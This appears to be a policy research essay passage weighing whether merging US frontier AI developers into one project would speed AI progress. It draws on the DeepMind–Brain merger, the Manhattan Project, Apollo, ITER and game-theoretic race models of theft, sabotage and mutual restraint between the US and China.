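Google merged its DeepMind and Brain research groups to speed up its work on AI. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Demis Hassabis, who became head of the combined laboratory, told staff in a note that it needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and make decisions more simply (Google DeepMind, 2023). He also promised to develop AI safely, but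 Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT at the time, and some employees said it was compromising on misinformation and other harms to do so.

Google later caught up, at least briefly, when Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on Epoch AI's index about two and a half years after the merger. Nobody can tell how much the merger contributed, because AI companies' computing power also grew enormously in those years, OpenAI's success gave Google a strong reason to hurry, and there is no way to observe how Google would have done with separate laboratories. It might have advanced just as quickly, or more quickly.

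The case still shows what managers expect from pooling researchers. Google already owned both laboratories' chips, so Pichai and Hassabis must have expected much of the gain to come from better cooperation and faster decisions. The merger left every outside competitor in place, and their competition pressed Google to use those gains. A national merger would bring the same expected gains in coordination but remove the domestic competitors.

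The merger may also have reduced the variety of research. Colleagues had typically seen DeepMind as a place for ideas without direct uses in Google's products, and Alba and Love saw the merger as a sign of closer integration with the rest of the company. But Google Research remained separate and kept subjects such as quantum computing and health, so the company did not put all its research under one plan.

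### One management instead of the best of several

A merged project might also be run worse than the best of today's companies. Progress depends on many small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run, when to abandon a method and how to debug a failed training run. Companies differ in how well they make these decisions, and when several compete, the best-run one can set the pace of progress. If management quality were equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from worst to best, the best of five companies would on average be five-sixths of the way up, while a single project chosen at random would be halfway up.

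A merged project would also have more compute, so the size of the possible loss matters. The five American developers' combined chips would give it 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. If it devoted the same share to research and were equally well run, it would advance 1.87 times as fast as OpenAI under Gan's square-root assumption. Bad management would cancel this gain only if it cut the project's progress to about 53 per cent of what OpenAI would achieve with the same chips. Management would have to be very bad to do this, but slow hiring, strict secrecy and political interference could all contribute.

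A government could put the most successful company in charge and let the other teams adopt its methods. That would remove much of the disadvantage of merging at first, but less of it later, because the best company today may not stay the best. Google invented the transformer but was slow to turn it into a popular chatbot, and OpenAI's success revealed the mistake and forced Google to respond. If Google had been the only developer, the whole field would have moved at its cautious pace, and outsiders could not easily have told whether the delay came from prudence or poor judgement.

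A slowdown caused by bad management helps safety less than a planned one. Researchers who lose months to unclear orders may not use that time to test models, and a badly run project may also neglect its safety work. Still, an accidental delay could reduce the danger if separate safety teams continue to learn while capabilities advance slowly.

### Researchers who leave

Pooling also works only if researchers stay. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (October 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 research laboratories founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded one of the best known, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. It raised $1 billion within four months and has now raised a reported $8 billion.

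These laboratories do not yet have the money to match the largest developers. Safe Superintelligence's total funding would pay for about two months of OpenAI's expected $50 billion compute spending in 2026. But the smaller laboratories add variety, including in safety research. Safe Superintelligence says it will develop capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Conjecture, another start-up, has investigated systems with limited capabilities that reason in ways people can understand and control. A merger that absorbed or closed such laboratories could lose safety ideas along with competing products.

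To keep its monopoly, a merged project would need the government to stop former employees from building frontier models elsewhere. The least intrusive way would be to ban private training runs above a certain size, as Forethought's Intelsat plan proposes, or to control who may buy the newest chips. Researchers could still leave, publish and experiment on a small scale. But if small-scale work led to much more efficient training methods, the government would have to lower the size limit or restrict the research itself.

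The government could go further and forbid staff to work for competitors, classify their methods as state secrets, or prevent investors from funding new laboratories. Each rule would preserve more of the project's advantage but make the project less attractive to join, and some of the best researchers might leave before the rules took effect. Others could move abroad unless allied countries adopted similar rules or the government restricted travel.

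A project that meant to slow down would need such limits most. Researchers who wanted to go faster would have a reason to leave, and investors a reason to fund them, because an outside laboratory could overtake a project that was deliberately waiting. An outside laboratory would be much less likely to overtake a fast project that had most of the chips.

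## What past national and allied projects show about speed

Supporters of a merged AI project often point to the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, which the United States achieved within a few years by putting the work under one authority. Both projects also had a deadline and far more money than earlier efforts, so their speed alone does not show how much consolidation contributed. Slower projects, and the early years of the fast ones, help separate these causes.

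### Two atomic projects become one

Britain and the United States first studied the atomic bomb separately. *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022) traces the British effort to a March 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham. They calculated that a bomb would need kilograms rather than tons of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion. In July 1941 a government committee known as MAUD reported that such a bomb was feasible, and Britain began a development programme under the cover name Tube Alloys. The committee hoped for a bomb by the end of 1943. But *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years* (Brown) reports that a year after the committee's report, Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant for separating uranium-235.

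The American programme had a single official body, the Uranium Committee, from October 1939. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes it as badly run and short of resources. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British project, flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why nobody had replied to the report, and took its findings directly to the American physicist Ernest Lawrence. Both men then pressed for a much larger programme.

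General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project for the US Army in September 1942. The programme spent $1.8 billion over the next three years, more than 100 times the $15 million spent in the previous three. The government had run an official programme in both periods, so central control cannot explain the change in pace. More money, better managers and top priority for scarce materials are more likely reasons.

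The British results that helped bring about this expansion came from a separate project. British scientists also told the Americans that their bomb design would fizzle because it relied on slow neutrons, a problem the American team had missed for two years. The Americans later corrected a British measurement that had wrongly ruled out graphite for reactors. German scientists made the same mistake about graphite and never caught it. Much of the benefit of cooperation therefore came from independent teams checking each other's work, which did not require a merger.

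Negotiating the merger took a long time. In October 1941, when Britain was ahead, Roosevelt suggested coordinating the two programmes or running them jointly. Churchill replied coolly two months later. By the time he asked for an equal partnership in June 1942, the Americans were overtaking Britain and Roosevelt was no longer interested, as Lee recounts. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces a December 1942 letter in which James Conant, one of the programme's scientific leaders, argued for withholding most of the work from Britain. Conant thought that sharing made sense only if it helped to win the war, and that secrecy would be easier to control without the British.

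The exchange of information between Britain and the United States almost stopped. By the time it resumed, engineers had settled the design of the largest uranium plant and could not adopt British proposals that required major changes. The two governments had taken 22 months to get from Roosevelt's offer to an agreement, partly because each was reluctant to share while it was ahead. The leading AI developer, or the leading state in an alliance, would have the same reason to hold back, and work could slow while the partners argued over terms.

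The *Quebec Agreement* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1943) settled the dispute on 19 August. It says the two countries could finish the bomb sooner by pooling their "brains and resources", and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources needed for the war. A later State Department paper says the agreement's only aim was to complete the bomb as early as possible.

Under the agreement, a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would decide the programme of work and allocate scarce materials, but it met only eight times in two years, and Groves ran the project. The agreement promised a full exchange of scientific research but left the design and operation of large plants to special arrangements. Groves's biographer Robert Norris explains in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves used this wording to withhold information.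 Britain gave up its own wartime project and sent its scientists to work under American managers.

### How much time the merger saved

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Britain sent only 19 scientists to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and about 35 to Berkeley in California, but six of those at Los Alamos led joint groups. Fakley's *The British Mission* also credits one of them, James Tuck, with suggesting the explosive lenses that helped compress the plutonium evenly. A few experts could make a difference because top scientists were scarce, and Ord argues that no country could have gained many more of them before the war ended.

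Historians have not reliably estimated how much time the merger saved, and Fakley sees no objective way to measure the British contribution. Groves said that the United States could have managed without it. Lee agrees that the Americans would still have built a bomb before Germany, but thinks it might not have been ready by August 1945. Bruno Rossi, a physicist at Los Alamos, said that the plutonium bomb could not have exploded that month without Tuck's work. Someone else might have had Tuck's idea a little later, so these judgements suggest that the merger saved the United States months at most.

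Britain probably saved much more time. Its officials had concluded in 1943 that an independent programme could not produce a bomb in time to affect the war in Europe. When Britain later built its own, it took almost six years, from January 1947 to October 1952, even with the knowledge its scientists had brought back from America. Merging does not explain the whole difference, because Britain was then working in peacetime on a small budget. The weaker partner still gained most, but the pace of frontier AI would depend mainly on how much a merger helped the strongest developer.

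The merger also made the project less secure. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission, passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union, and Wellerstein considers him the most important of the wartime atomic spies.

### Several methods under one command

The way Groves and his colleagues organised the work probably saved more time than the merger with Tube Alloys. The MAUD report had recommended only gaseous diffusion for producing bomb material and dismissed the other methods, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. The Americans paid for several methods at once because nobody knew which would work in time. The table uses Ord's figures for the methods' share of the project's cost.

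| Method | Share of cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion, which filters uranium gas through fine barriers | 26% | Became the main separation process |
| Electromagnetic separation, which sorts uranium atoms with magnets | 24% | Easiest to get working, but the most expensive for each unit of enrichment |
| Thermal diffusion, which separates uranium using heat | 1% | Could not reach weapons grade, but worked well as a first step |
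| Centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it | Not given separately | Abandoned during the war |
| Plutonium, made from uranium in reactors | 20% | Produced more bombs than the uranium route, at about a third of the cost |

The uranium and plutonium routes produced their first bombs within three days of each other. In hindsight, the project could have saved most of its money by choosing plutonium alone, but that would have been risky. Scientists discovered partway through that an impurity would make plutonium misfire in a simple bomb, so they had to develop a much harder design that squeezed the metal inwards. Ord suspects they might have given up on plutonium if they had foreseen this problem.

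Having a single command also made it easier to combine the separation methods. Late in the war, managers realised that each method worked best at a different level of purity, so they ran them in sequence. If separate companies had each owned one method, they would first have had to agree on prices and share secrets.

However, the project explored some methods less well than others. Ord thinks the American team settled too quickly on one basic centrifuge design and then made only small changes to it. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with relatively minor innovations, and these machines were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

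### Apollo and the Soviet design bureaus

In the 1950s the US Army, Navy and Air Force ran separate rocket programmes. NASA, the civilian space agency founded in 1958, took over the Army's main rocket team two years later. In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA achieved it in July 1969. Companies such as Boeing and Grumman competed for contracts to build the rockets and spacecraft, but NASA chose the route, set the schedule and controlled the budget, which exceeded 4 per cent of federal spending in 1966.

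The Soviet Union had a state-run economy but no equivalent of NASA. Its design bureaus, each under a powerful chief designer, competed for money and political approval. In August 1964 the government assigned a Moon landing, planned for 1967–68, to Sergei Korolev's bureau and a separate flight around the Moon, using a different rocket, to Vladimir Chelomei's. Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, disagreed with Korolev about fuel and would not build the engines Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to a bureau that specialised in aircraft engines, and his N1 rocket needed 30 of its engines in the first stage. All four test launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and the government halted the programme in 1974.

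Historians commonly blame the rivalry between the bureaus, the late start, the smaller budget and Korolev's death in 1966. Engineers also had no stand for testing the complete first stage before launch. The same system of bureaus had put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961, using versions of an existing missile. Rivalry seems to have done more harm when the goal required a huge new rocket and the country could not afford to develop several lunar systems properly. By analogy, splitting compute between AI developers would slow progress more if the next advance needed one enormous training run than if it needed many smaller experiments.

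NASA had no domestic rival during the Apollo programme, but it was still not cautious. Kennedy's deadline and the contest with the Soviet Union gave it strong reasons to hurry. In January 1967, three astronauts died during a ground test when fire broke out in a cabin filled with pure oxygen and containing flammable materials. NASA redesigned the spacecraft, and the first Apollo crew flew more than 20 months after the accident.

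### ITER and work divided by nationality

ITER, an experimental reactor in southern France, is meant to show that fusing light atoms can produce useful amounts of energy. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. They kept their own fusion programmes, so ITER was only a partial merger. The European Union bears about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each. The members contribute mostly parts rather than cash.

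| Date of plan | Start of operation | Start of experiments with full fusion fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The 2024 plan replaced a brief first test with a later start using a more complete machine, so the dates in the middle column are not exactly comparable. The planned date for using full fusion fuel still slipped by 12 years between the 2010 and 2024 plans.

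ITER's members wanted their industries to learn how to build fusion equipment, so they divided even closely related parts among themselves. Europe makes five of the nine sections of the reactor's main chamber, for example, and South Korea makes four. Each member's agency places its own contracts and answers to its own government, so ITER's central managers had to fit together parts from suppliers they did not control. An outside review in 2013 criticised the project's management, and the members later gave the director more authority. ITER still had to repair chamber sections whose edges did not fit properly and cooling pipes that had cracked.

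The division of work explains only part of ITER's delay. Nobody had built such a machine before, the pandemic disrupted manufacturing, and no member risked military defeat or losing a race if ITER finished late. Countries can also share a project without dividing the work this way. The members of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, contribute mainly money, and CERN directed the construction of its Large Hadron Collider, which started in 2008, about three years late.

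An allied AI consortium could follow CERN's example by collecting money or chips from its members and letting one team train the models. Forethought's Intelsat plan is similar, because the project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. The problem would return if each government insisted that its own laboratories build part of the system.

### Conditions for speed

| Project | Who made the main decisions | Urgency | How leaders divided the work | Planned finish | Actual finish |
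|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US Army, with scientific advisers | World war | Mainly by ability, within secrecy rules | Before the war ended | Summer 1945 |
| Apollo | NASA | Cold War and a public deadline | By contract | End of 1969 | July 1969 |
| Soviet Moon landing | Political leaders, with rival bureaus | Cold War, but a late start | Partly by the bureaus' influence | 1967–68 | Never |
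| ITER | Seven members | Low | Largely by nationality | 2016 | 2034 at the earliest |

All four projects had a known goal, so a known goal alone does not make a project fast. A central authority is not enough either, since the Uranium Committee achieved little. The fast projects combined a strong central authority with urgency, plenty of money and work shared mainly by merit. Because these conditions occurred together, the four cases cannot show how much each one contributed. The Soviet rocket and ITER suggest, however, that central authority matters most when many parts must fit together and no partner can finish alone.

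Ord distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress that talented people can make, from "grind", the steady progress that comes from adding money and labour. The Manhattan Project involved a lot of grind. About 60 per cent of its budget went to Oak Ridge, where the uranium separation plants were, and only 8 per cent went to scientific work. A government can speed up grind by building more plants, but it cannot decide when an insight will come.

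### How frontier AI differs

A government could not repeat the hundredfold rise in spending that created the Manhattan Project. Companies already spend several times as much on AI as the Manhattan Project would cost today at its peak share of national income. Increasing the four largest companies' capital spending a hundredfold would cost more than twice annual US GDP. The Manhattan Project also drew scientists away from other work, whereas many leading AI researchers already work for frontier developers. A merged AI project would therefore mostly reorganize an already very large effort.

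The route to AGI is also less settled than the route to the bomb was. By 1942 physicists knew what a bomb had to do and roughly how much material it would need. AI developers disagree about what would count as AGI and whether current methods can reach it. If they need only more compute, the remaining work resembles building the plants at Oak Ridge, and a merged project with enough money could speed it up. If they need new ideas, a project that commits too early to one method could repeat the mistake with the centrifuge.

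Ord also stresses that new technologies such as AI are not simply weapons and that the world is not on the brink of total war. A merged project might therefore lack the urgency behind the bomb, unless governments came to see AI as they saw the bomb. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were also told to finish quickly, so their speed is weak evidence of how fast a project would move if it were told to wait.

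Famous examples also mislead because people remember state projects that succeeded and forget many that failed. A politician who wants a "Manhattan Project" for AI is thinking of Groves's organisation, not Briggs's committee, which was also an official American bomb programme. Ord's history partly corrects for this by including the failures. All five major powers he studies started state atomic programmes during the war, and only the American one, with British help, produced a bomb before the war ended. But the United States was also much richer than the others and safer from attack, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of organisation.

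Slow projects can also give a biased picture. ITER, for example, is well known partly because it is so late. A fairer test would list all the research programmes that governments had merged, including the forgotten ones, and compare them with competing teams' work on similar technologies. Until someone makes that comparison, the success of Apollo and the Manhattan Project is weak evidence about whether a merged AI project would be equally fast.

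## How a rival bloc would respond

Supporters of a merged American project expect its speed to ease the race with China, because a larger lead would give the project less reason to hurry and more time to work on safety before China catches up. Forethought notes that this is somewhat paradoxical, since American developers would go faster at first so that they could slow down later.

The argument works only if China's pace stays the same. China could merge its own developers, spend more on them, steal American models or try to stop the American project, and any of these would reduce the lead.

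### Four combinations of mergers

Gan's equation for the takeoff period allows a rough estimate. Suppose each bloc has three equal developers, every developer puts half its compute into research, and the follower's developers begin the takeoff six months after the leader's. Pooling three developers' chips then shortens a takeoff from 18 months to 12.5. The table's figures are new calculations from Gan's baseline inputs, in months from the day the leader begins.

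| Which blocs merge | Leader finishes (month) | Follower finishes (month) | Lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18.0 | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| Only the leader | 12.5 | 24.0 | 11.5 |
| Only the follower | 18.0 | 18.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 12.5 | 18.5 | 6.0 |

If only the leader merges, its lead almost doubles and domestic rivalry disappears, which is what supporters hope for. If only the follower merges, the lead falls to about two weeks. Companies in the leading bloc would then face a close foreign rival as well as each other, and their government would have a strong reason to merge them too. If both blocs merge, the lead returns to six months, but both finish five and a half months sooner than if neither had merged.

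The follower's finishing date also limits how slowly the leader can go. If the follower does not merge, a leader that insists on finishing first has until month 24, whether or not it merges itself. Merging lets the leader reach advanced models sooner and spend more of that time studying them. This helps if safety researchers learn most from the most capable models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents this argument for speed but rejects the case for racing as a whole. The extra study time doesn't help in Gan's model, where safety knowledge grows at the same rate whatever models exist. If the follower merges too, the leader's deadline moves up to month 18.5.

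The example probably overstates the follower's gain from merging, because China has fewer chips to pool. If the follower had only two equal developers to merge, it would finish in month 20.4, and mergers in both blocs would leave a lead of 7.9 months. The table also keeps the research share at 50 per cent, although a project without domestic rivals might choose a lower one.

A longer lead lets the leader slow down only if the leader considers it long enough. Amodei writes that the democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, Qian suspects the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If so, a merger could add months to the lead without making the leader feel free to slow down.

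### Stealing from one project instead of several

A follower that steals the leader's model can remove most of the lead at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot currently keep out a determined state. They place the companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, while only level five would stop the most important operations of the best-equipped states. The follower would still need chips and skilled staff to run and improve the stolen model.

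A merger leaves a thief fewer places to break into. Suppose three separate companies have equally good models, and each has a 70 per cent chance of keeping its model secret. The thief needs only one model, and if the three outcomes are independent, the chance that all three companies keep their models secret is 0.7^3, or about 34 per cent. A merged project with the same defences would have a 70 per cent chance. Its defences would probably be better too, since Forethought expects it to have more money and access to the government's best security.

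But a single project would be a more valuable target. China might attack it harder, and might attack before its defences were ready. In the example, the merger makes theft more likely only if heavier attacks cut the project's chance of keeping its model secret from 70 to below 34 per cent. A very large project could also have more weak points than the companies it replaced, because every additional employee or building is one more thing to protect. Klaus Fuchs passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to Moscow despite its military security.

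Forethought cannot tell which effect is larger. It expects a merger to do more to keep out criminals and weaker states than to keep out China, which has the skill to break in and would have the strongest reason to try. A government could get part of the benefit without a merger by requiring or providing better security at separate companies.

Chinese developers can learn from American models without breaking in, by training their own models on the American models' answers, a method called distillation. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of using this method aggressively and maliciously, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A merged project that kept its best models to itself would largely prevent distillation, but a single licensed company with just as much compute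 would not if it sold access to its best models.

### Sabotage

A government that expects to lose the race may try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI and will disable any project that threatens to create one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, a US Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation.

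*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks that escalate from hacking and tampering with models to destroying data centres or the supply of AI chips. The threat alone might slow development, because each side would avoid work that could provoke the other. This deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can damage it. A merged project might make both easier if it put most of its chips at a few large sites, but strict secrecy would make it harder to tell how far the work had got.

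There are good reasons to doubt such a standoff would last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that cyberattacks have rarely caused severe and precisely targeted damage, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. If a project became very hard to hack, its rival could threaten it only with missiles. Better chips and training methods would also eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make easy targets. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

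Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power, because decoys, mobile weapons and the impossibility of a realistic test would leave the attacker too unsure of success. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a government might still attack if it feared that its rival was about to gain the ability to attack safely. A merged project under military protection could easily create that fear.

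China could also blockade Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Forethought mentions this as one possible response to an American merger. A blockade would probably slow the American bloc more than China, because US export rules already keep the best chips from Chinese buyers. The American lead would then shrink, and AI development would slow overall. Any gain in safety would depend on the two countries avoiding a war.

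### Six companies or two blocs

Most responses are less dramatic, and the simplest is to spend more. A standard economic model of contests, associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, shows how total spending depends on the number of rivals. Each of *n* rivals spends an amount *x* to win a prize worth *V*, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the spending. If everyone spends the same, one more unit of spending raises a rival's chance by (*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*). Rivals stop adding money when this increase, multiplied by *V*, is worth exactly the one unit it costs. Each then spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and all of them together spend

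*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

The following calculation applies the formula to AI and is new, not a published estimate. Suppose six equal companies, three in each bloc, compete for the prize and together spend 5*V*/6. If both blocs merge their companies, the two remaining projects together spend *V*/2, which is 40 per cent less. This saving disappears if the merger makes the prize seem two thirds larger, because the two projects would then spend half of 5*V*/3, which is again 5*V*/6.

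| Contestants | Spending by each | Total spending | Growth in the prize that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six companies | 0.14*V* | 0.83*V* | – |
| One merged project and three companies | 0.19*V* | 0.75*V* | 11% |
| Two merged projects | 0.25*V* | 0.50*V* | 67% |

If only one bloc merges, the saving is small, and a slightly more valuable prize cancels it. If both merge, the saving is much harder to cancel unless both governments come to value the prize more. If only one government does, it would have to value the prize at five times *V* before total spending returned to its old level, because the other government would partly give up and the first would then need less money to beat it.

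Progress can speed up even when total spending falls. Each of the two merged projects spends 1.8 times as much as one of the six companies did. If the money buys research compute and Gan's square-root assumption holds, the leading project advances 34 per cent faster even though the world spends 40 per cent less. If the prize also grows by two thirds, each project spends three times as much as a company did and advances 73 per cent faster. The contest therefore supports the claim that mergers reduce wasteful rivalry, but not the claim that they delay AGI.

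### Whether a merger makes the prize look bigger

Companies compete for customers and investors. Governments also worry about their military position, and they would have much more influence over the pace of development in a merged project. A merger could therefore change how much winning matters to whoever sets the pace, either because the rival government becomes more alarmed or because a government that was already alarmed takes over decisions that companies used to make.

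A government that merged its developers to win the race might make its rival more alarmed, because the merger would signal a belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has proposed a programme explicitly "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The case for racing assumes both this advantage and that states put their survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if both assumptions were true, a race would be extremely dangerous because it would make war between great powers and loss of control over AI more likely. It would also threaten liberal democracy.

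Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, since one country's haste may convince the other that restraint is impossible. Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously racing towards superintelligence now but may feel forced to if Americans keep describing the situation as a race.

The American and Chinese governments already describe AI as a prize of great national importance. Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). These views took hold while the AI companies were still separate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.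 From 2018, American technology companies used those fears to argue against regulation, and defence companies used them to win a larger role for AI in the military.

Governments' actions have not always matched their rhetoric. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that researchers still move between the two countries, that many leading models are free to download, and that governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems. None of this would be likely in an all-out race, so a merger could still intensify the competition considerably.

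Even if no government changed its mind, a merger would give more weight to how much governments value winning, and a government could easily value it two thirds more than a company does. But a government also has to answer for harm to its population, most of which a company can ignore, so one that took the danger of catastrophe seriously might value winning less than the companies do. The size of the change would depend on which concern was stronger, and nobody has measured either.

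### Two governments choosing a pace

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets out when two governments would restrain themselves. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that builds AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the danger of catastrophe.

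Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half. Accelerating against a restrained rival is therefore worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs *c*. Two outcomes are possible:

- If the gain is larger than *c*, both countries accelerate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
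- If the gain is smaller than *c*, each country prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, because the danger then exists anyway.

A merger could turn the second situation into the first. Suppose that being first is worth 80 units more than being second and that the danger subtracts 12 units. If a restrained country still has a 40 per cent chance of winning against an accelerating one, acceleration gains 8 units, which is less than the 12 lost to danger, so restraint can last. If pooled compute makes acceleration more effective and reduces that chance to 30 per cent, the gain rises to 16 units, which exceeds the loss, and restraint breaks down. A larger perceived prize also makes restraint harder to sustain, while stronger evidence of danger makes it easier.

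Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with a chance *p* that AGI does not arrive in a given round. In rounds without AGI, a country earns *C* if both are restrained and *F* if it accelerates alone. When each country keeps to one pace throughout, mutual restraint lasts if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

In the example after the merger, the second bracket equals 4. Restraint has to yield only 0.44 units more per round than acceleration if the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent, but 4 units more if the chance is 50 per cent. The temptation to break an agreement therefore grows as AGI approaches, which happens sooner when projects move faster. Countries can also agree to punish a cheat by accelerating permanently, but this deters cheating only if they can detect it.

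Katzke and Futerman believe that the two countries are in the second situation, which they call a trust dilemma: each would hold back if it could trust the other to do so. Abraham and colleagues are more cautious, because the answer depends on whether both governments think the danger outweighs the advantage of winning. In their model, the two countries have the same information and interests, one reckless country creates as much danger as two, and each government sets the pace for all its companies. That last assumption fits two merged projects better than today's separate developers, so the model is more useful for understanding what would follow a merger than for judging whether merging is wise.

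### Close rivals and hidden capabilities

The model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts that the leader of a race takes more precautions as its lead grows. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends this model to two states and adds luck, so the state with the better technology usually but not always wins. In their model, a race is decisive if a small advantage makes victory almost certain. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to change who wins.

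A larger lead raises the follower's safety level much less than the leader's. When luck plays almost no part and each state knows the other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity *e*, as in the original model. The follower's safety level is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. With enmity at 0.9, doubling the lead from 0.45 to 0.9 raises the leader's safety from 50 to 100 per cent, but the follower's only from 5 to 10 per cent. The follower's safety matters if its tests can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races become more dangerous when the loser's precautions also affect the total risk, since each state then gains less from its own care.

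Falling behind may even make a hostile rival more reckless. In an earlier model by Eoghan Stafford and others, which Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise, a wider gap lowers the risk between states with little enmity but raises it between bitter rivals. A merger that widened the American lead could therefore make the American project more careful and Chinese developers less so, and the race would not necessarily be safer overall.

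A merger could also make it harder for each side to know how its capabilities compare with its rival's. Companies release their models, so anyone can test them and compare the scores, but a national project might release nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when states are open about their capabilities, those that discover a large gap compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety sharply. Openness is safer on balance unless the race is very decisive.

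American policy in the 1950s fits both effects. The US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting. The United States built missiles quickly in response. When it discovered the error in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, President Eisenhower did not treat satellites as urgent until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then gave its own programme priority and launched a satellite four months later.

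In the collection on AGI and security, Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period when states are unsure of each other's progress. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same collection because he thinks speed leads companies and countries to cut corners. Both arguments count against a secret merged project, which would be fast but not open.

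### The Soviet response to the Manhattan Project

The Soviet Union reacted to the American bomb programme in two stages. In April 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov warned Stalin that Western scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, which suggested they were working on it in secret. The government restarted its atomic research later that year and put Igor Kurchatov in charge in 1943. Spies kept him informed about the American work, but his programme remained small during the war.

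The Soviet Union reacted more strongly after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Within two weeks, Stalin created a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, and gave the bomb priority over almost everything else. The first Soviet bomb, which closely followed the American plutonium design, exploded in August 1949, about four years after the first American test.

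This history supports the worry that theft can shorten a lead. It is weaker evidence that a merger provokes a rival, because Stalin responded to proof that the bomb worked, not to how the Americans had organised the project. The Soviet Union also had few resources to spare while it fought for survival until 1945, so its slow start doesn't show that it was unconcerned. In peacetime, a rival could react to the announcement of a merger without waiting for results. It would notice the merger, since Flyorov became suspicious when just a few physicists suddenly stopped publishing.

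### China's policy in 2025 and 2026

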